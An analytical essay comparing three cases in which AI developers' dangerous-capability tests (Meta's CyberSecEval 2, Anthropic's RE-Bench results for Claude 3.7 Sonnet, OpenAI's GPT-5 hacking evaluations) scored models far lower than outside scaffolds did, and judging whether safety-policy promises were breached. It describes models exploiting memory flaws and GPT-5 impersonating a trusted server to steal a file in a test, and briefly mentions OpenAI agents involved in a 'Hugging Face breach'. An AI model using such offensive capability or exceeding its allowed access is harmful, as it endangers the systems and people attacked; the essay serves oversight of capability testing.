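Meta almost certainly had no safety framework when it published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, because OpenAI was still calling Meta's Frontier AI Framework "recent" a year later. In 2023 Meta and other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing for hacking ability, but those commitments didn't specify how hard a company had to try to draw out a model's abilities. Meta therefore had no duty to meet a particular standard of elicitation, and the remaining questions are about how good the test was.

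One part of the suite measures whether a model can exploit flaws in programs of about 100 lines. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) generates these programs at random, so a model can't easily succeed by memorising answers. Most models did not fully solve the tests, though models that were better at coding scored higher. Meta's team concluded from the low scores that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

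The test gave the model only a program's source code and required it to reply with a single string of text that would trigger the flaw. The model could not write out any reasoning, run the program or try again after an error. One of the programs reads a number, then the length of a text, then the text itself. GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. The program would read the first four As as a length of more than a billion characters and stop with an error because the text was too short, so running the program once would reveal the mistake.

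Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran the tests in a scaffold called Naptime. It lets the model reason in writing, look through the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an attack for automatic checking. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's set-up and got 2% for GPT-4 Turbo, where Meta had reported 5%, so the two teams' results are close enough to compare. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tests, where the model must make a program write past the end of a block of memory.

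| Model | Meta's set-up, 1 try | Meta's set-up, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

The rise from 5% to 100% was in the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Google's team didn't retest any Meta model, so its result shows that Meta's method was weak but doesn't show what Meta's own models could do.

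Extra attempts explain little of the rise. Twenty tries in Meta's set-up took GPT-4 Turbo only to 20%, while one try in Naptime scored 71%. Even the 20% overstates the model's success, because the tests give half marks for an input of roughly the right length, and every solution in those reruns was of this kind. The model therefore half-solved about 40% of the tests and fully solved none.

Naptime added reasoning, tools and feedback together, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely gained from it, so Naptime didn't contain the answers. The instructions partly held back Gemini 1.5 Flash because they never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, its score over twenty tries rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

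Google's other headline figure, a rise from 24% to 76% on tests of "advanced memory corruption", shrinks a lot when the same model is compared under the same test conditions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, so the 24% must belong to a different model. Google also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt to 32%. Some of the programs also had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger. With that flaw removed and the detection tool in both set-ups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% over twenty tries with Meta's prompt and 55% in Naptime. On a single try, the scores were 26% and 32%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than without it.

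The gap on the buffer overflow tests is real, and Meta could have closed much of it with little effort. Glazunov and Brand cite papers from 2021 and 2022 on letting a model reason before it answers, and one from 2023 on letting it interact with its environment. Naptime took security specialists about a year to develop, but Glazunov and Brand describe its code browser, which they designed for large real-world programs, as excessive for tests this simple. A plain agent with a command line might have found most of the same solutions.

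Meta has a partial defence. Bhatt and colleagues built the suite for others to use, and deliberately didn't tie it to any particular system around the model. A single bare prompt is a fair way to rank models against each other. They also warned that models may get better at writing exploits as they get better at programming. But the remark about attack and defence is a claim about danger, and a test that forbids reasoning can't support it. Meta's next version, CyberSecEval 3, listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

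No capability threshold depended on the result, so better elicitation would not have triggered any promised safeguards. Google's team also agreed with part of Meta's conclusion. It thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work, because every program in the test has a flaw, while much of real research is finding where to look.

Meta's test was weak, but Meta had not promised a better one, so the evidence does not support a finding of breach. That conclusion would change if a Meta policy in force in April 2024 turned out to specify a level of elicitation.

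### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RE-Bench

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it had already explicitly promised to match realistic attackers. The promise is in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied at the time because the policy's changelog dates version 2.0 to October 15, 2024 and version 2.1 to March 31, 2025. Version 2.2 later repeated the promise.

Two related duties matter just as much in this case. Anthropic had to check during testing that the results came from the model's capabilities "rather than issues with the test design". It also wrote that it should take into account outside evaluations of "our models (or similar models)" when available.

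The threshold was the ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work or to speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic could rule this out by showing that the model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

Anthropic's account of the tests describes a serious effort. The company gave the model tools, prompts with worked examples and an external memory, had it review its own work, and revised the prompts after studying failures. For the bug-fixing tests, it reported the score of the production model, which had safety training. The policy called for a version without safety mechanisms where these could hide the ability being tested, but a model has little reason to refuse to fix ordinary bugs, so using the production model probably made no difference.

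Anthropic measured an average score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four modified tasks from METR's RE-Bench, and 0.21 for the previous Sonnet. But METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that older model on the same subset, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The two teams' scores for the older model differ by 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

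#### Whether 0.21 and 0.51 measure the same thing

Anthropic warned that the scores were "not directly comparable" because of its infrastructure, but the modified tasks are another possible cause. The scoring method may matter more than either. Anthropic reported an average, whereas METR has used a best-of-many method. Google's later switch to that method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 0.6, about twice the gap here. If METR's 0.51 is a best-of-many figure, the scoring method could account for the whole gap.

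Stein-Perlman assumes that the cause is worse elicitation, but allows that Anthropic may have had a good reason for its lower scores. Anthropic's own explanation raises a different problem. If its infrastructure held the model back, the low score partly reflects the test's design, which Anthropic was supposed to check for under the policy. Anthropic said it aimed to reduce the differences in a future release, but did not say how large they were.

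The gap could also be larger than it looks. Anthropic's chart of the RE-Bench results covers only runs that didn't fail. If Anthropic also left failed runs out of the averages, those averages overstate the model's performance.

METR tested the older model, so its score is not direct evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than the older model in Anthropic's set-up, so it would probably have done at least as well in METR's.

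#### What Anthropic could have known, and whether it mattered

Anthropic can't argue that the better method came too late, because METR had its result before the release and Anthropic referred to METR's reported scores when explaining why its own were different. As a non-profit, METR probably also counts as the kind of "moderately resourced group" whose techniques Anthropic's policy had to allow for.

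Anthropic set no pass mark for RE-Bench, so how much a better test would have changed depends on its other results. The model scored 23% on hard bug-fixing tasks, well short of the 50% threshold. On the near-duplicates task, it succeeded in 4 of 30 runs, which Anthropic called close to the 20% threshold. Two more successes would have reached it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 runs about a quarter of the time.

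METR's score for the older model was 2.4 times Anthropic's. If better elicitation had raised the other two results by the same factor, the model would have solved about 56% of the bug-fixing tasks and succeeded in about 32% of the near-duplicate runs, both over the thresholds. This is the worst case for Anthropic, not a forecast, since some or all of that factor may come from differences in counting, and a scaffold that helps with machine-learning research may do little for bug fixing.

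If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed those marks, Anthropic would have lost the evidence it used to rule out the full threshold, though the result would not have proved that the model could automate a researcher's job. Anthropic used the two-to-eight-hour tasks as an earlier checkpoint, and a model that reached it would next be tested for the full threshold. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, its lower level of safeguards, and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

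Whether Anthropic breached its policy remains an open question, but this case comes closest of the three to supporting that finding. Two records would settle most of the question. METR's individual runs would show whether its average for the older Sonnet was also near 0.21, in which case there was no elicitation gap to explain. Anthropic's internal Capability Report, which the policy required, would show whether the company had considered METR's result. If METR's average was far higher and the report did not address METR's result, a breach would be supported.

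### GPT-5, XBOW and Irregular

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, in which it had promised to test with the highest settings and the "best presently-available scaffolds".

OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public hacking puzzles. It gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools and a harness for running commands, ran each puzzle 16 times and reported pass@12. It also ran the model 30 times on each of five simulated networks. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as o3 on the puzzles and solved none of the networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not meet its High threshold for hacking, and repeated its warning that better scaffolding could raise the scores substantially.

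Two details in OpenAI's own account raise doubts about the test, regardless of what outsiders found later. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of the networks in 2 of its 30 runs, and with hints it did much better than the larger model. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically worked for a shorter time. If so, the larger model may only have needed an instruction to keep going, but OpenAI reported no rerun with one.

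The other detail is that OpenAI didn't repeat its safety evaluations in the "pro" setting that ChatGPT offered for GPT-5, which uses more computing for parallel reasoning. OpenAI considered the ordinary results "strong proxies". It may have meant only its tests of harmful content and similar behaviour, but its hacking results include no pro scores either. A promise to use the highest settings, read literally, covers pro.

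OpenAI has a reasonable answer for the puzzles. Allowing twelve tries and counting any success is already generous, since an automatic check picks out the correct solution. OpenAI's answer is weaker for the networks, where parallel reasoning might improve each step of a long attack.

#### What XBOW's figures compare

Eight days after the release, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported very different results. XBOW sells a platform that finds security flaws in websites. With GPT-5, the platform passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark, compared with 55% with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. XBOW also repeated a run against live targets from HackerOne, a service through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time, which is the doubling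 in the title.

Both of XBOW's benchmark scores come from its own platform, so the 24-point gap between them measures the effect of replacing the model. Judging OpenAI's test requires knowing how much the platform adds to GPT-5. Measuring that would mean running GPT-5 on the same benchmark in a plain harness like OpenAI's, and XBOW published no such score.

OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with o3, and XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini, so both companies' results could be right. XBOW gave no score for o3 and said only that it hadn't got "much joy" out of the model. That remark suggests that GPT-5 was clearly better than o3 inside XBOW's platform, and so that OpenAI's tests missed a real improvement.

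XBOW's position is slightly odd. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment and that GPT-5 performed as expected in isolation, but they also concluded that the model must have much more security expertise than OpenAI's testing brought out. XBOW obviously benefits if people believe that a model needs a good platform, and nobody outside the company can rerun its internal benchmark.

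#### Whether XBOW's platform was "available"

The platform is far more elaborate than a generic agent. Its designers replaced tools that are easy for people but awkward for models to use with versions made for models. Separate agents specialise in different kinds of flaw, a coordinator built on the company's security expertise assigns the work, and validators check each reported exploit.

OpenAI could hardly have copied all this before the release, but it could have asked XBOW to test the model, as it asked another security company to. XBOW was already running the platform with other companies' models and had announced that it topped HackerOne's North American ranking. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether a service that its owner runs for customers counts as a "presently-available" scaffold.

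Using a public scaffold might not have been enough to match XBOW's results. *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (2025) describes a trial of GPT-5 in Strix, an agent available on GitHub, against deliberately vulnerable websites. After two and a half days and nearly 7 million tokens, it had found one flaw, and only after the author pointed it to the right place. The author calls the trial unscientific, admits to a bias against AI and had no access to XBOW's platform. Strix may also have been a poor tool. Still, the trial makes it harder to argue that any competent tester would have got XBOW's results.

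#### What Irregular found before the release

The security company OpenAI asked to test GPT-5 was Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Its testers gave the model up to 50 turns on each challenge, ran each challenge several times and used techniques meant to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed.

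In one of those, the model had to steal a file from a computer on a small network. After a direct attack failed, the model searched a shared file server, worked out from the logs how the target communicated, and impersonated the server the target trusted. This was close to the best solution.

Irregular found a clear improvement over o3 where OpenAI's own tests had found almost none. OpenAI published both results together, so a week before XBOW's post, readers had a warning that the in-house tests were missing something.

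Irregular saw GPT-5 identify the right path and then not take it, sometimes because the model didn't believe the path would work. It also saw the model pursue simpler ideas that led nowhere. It judged GPT-5 smarter than earlier models but not a dependable tool for attackers. A coordinator and a set of specialised agents might correct such lapses. That could explain why XBOW rated the model's performance highly even though Irregular found it unreliable, but nobody has tested this explanation.

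#### Whether a High rating would have followed

A model reaches High in hacking if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by carrying out a whole attack on a fairly well-defended target without human help, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically. Irregular concluded from its results that GPT-5 did neither.

XBOW's run on HackerOne is the best evidence against the second half of that conclusion, because its agents found and exploited flaws in live systems. But the same platform had already broken into more than half as many targets using Sonnet and Gemini. If those flaws were serious enough to count, XBOW had removed the bottleneck before GPT-5 existed, and the new model only improved its product. The post doesn't describe the flaws in enough detail to show how serious they were.

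A High rating would also have changed less in practice than usual. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High in biology, so its framework called for the stronger security controls anyway. A second High rating would have added safeguards against misuse for hacking and, on the stricter reading of the framework, against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use.

Whether there was a breach remains an open question. XBOW's figures alone are weak evidence of one, and the doubts about running time and the pro setting are at least as strong. Judging this requires GPT-5's score on XBOW's benchmark in the scaffold OpenAI used, which is missing. A score near 79% would mean that the platform added little and OpenAI's scaffold was good enough. A score near 30% would show a large elicitation gap, which would support a finding of breach if OpenAI also knew of better scaffolds it could have used and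 didn't try them.

### The three findings side by side

Two episodes from 2026 are not outside demonstrations, though they might look like stronger cases. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that the report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people answer such questions unreliably. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in this review but did not get a higher score out of the model. In the Hugging Face breach, the evidence that OpenAI had underestimated its models came from OpenAI's own agents during an internal test, so there is no outside method to compare with the developer's.

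| | CyberSecEval 2 (April 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the developer promised? | Nothing on elicitation | To match realistic attackers and consider outside results | To use the highest settings and best available scaffolds |
| How did it test? | One bare prompt, with no reasoning or tools | Tools, memory and revised prompts; average score | Command-line harness; pass@12 |
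| Developer's result | 5% for GPT-4 Turbo | 0.24, and 0.21 for the previous Sonnet | Close to o3 |
| Outside result | 100% for GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 for the previous Sonnet | 79%, against 55% for other models in the same platform |
| Do the results compare? | Yes, but neither is for a Meta model | Doubtful, because of modified tasks and perhaps different counting | No, because the tasks and the comparison models differ |
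| Was the better method known? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not "available" |
| Could it have changed the safeguards? | No | Yes, if the whole gain carried over to other tests | Yes, for hacking |
| Is a breach supported? | Not supported | Open | Open |
| What would change the finding? | A Meta policy from before the test that set a level of elicitation | METR's individual runs and Anthropic's Capability Report | GPT-5's score on XBOW's benchmark in OpenAI's scaffold |
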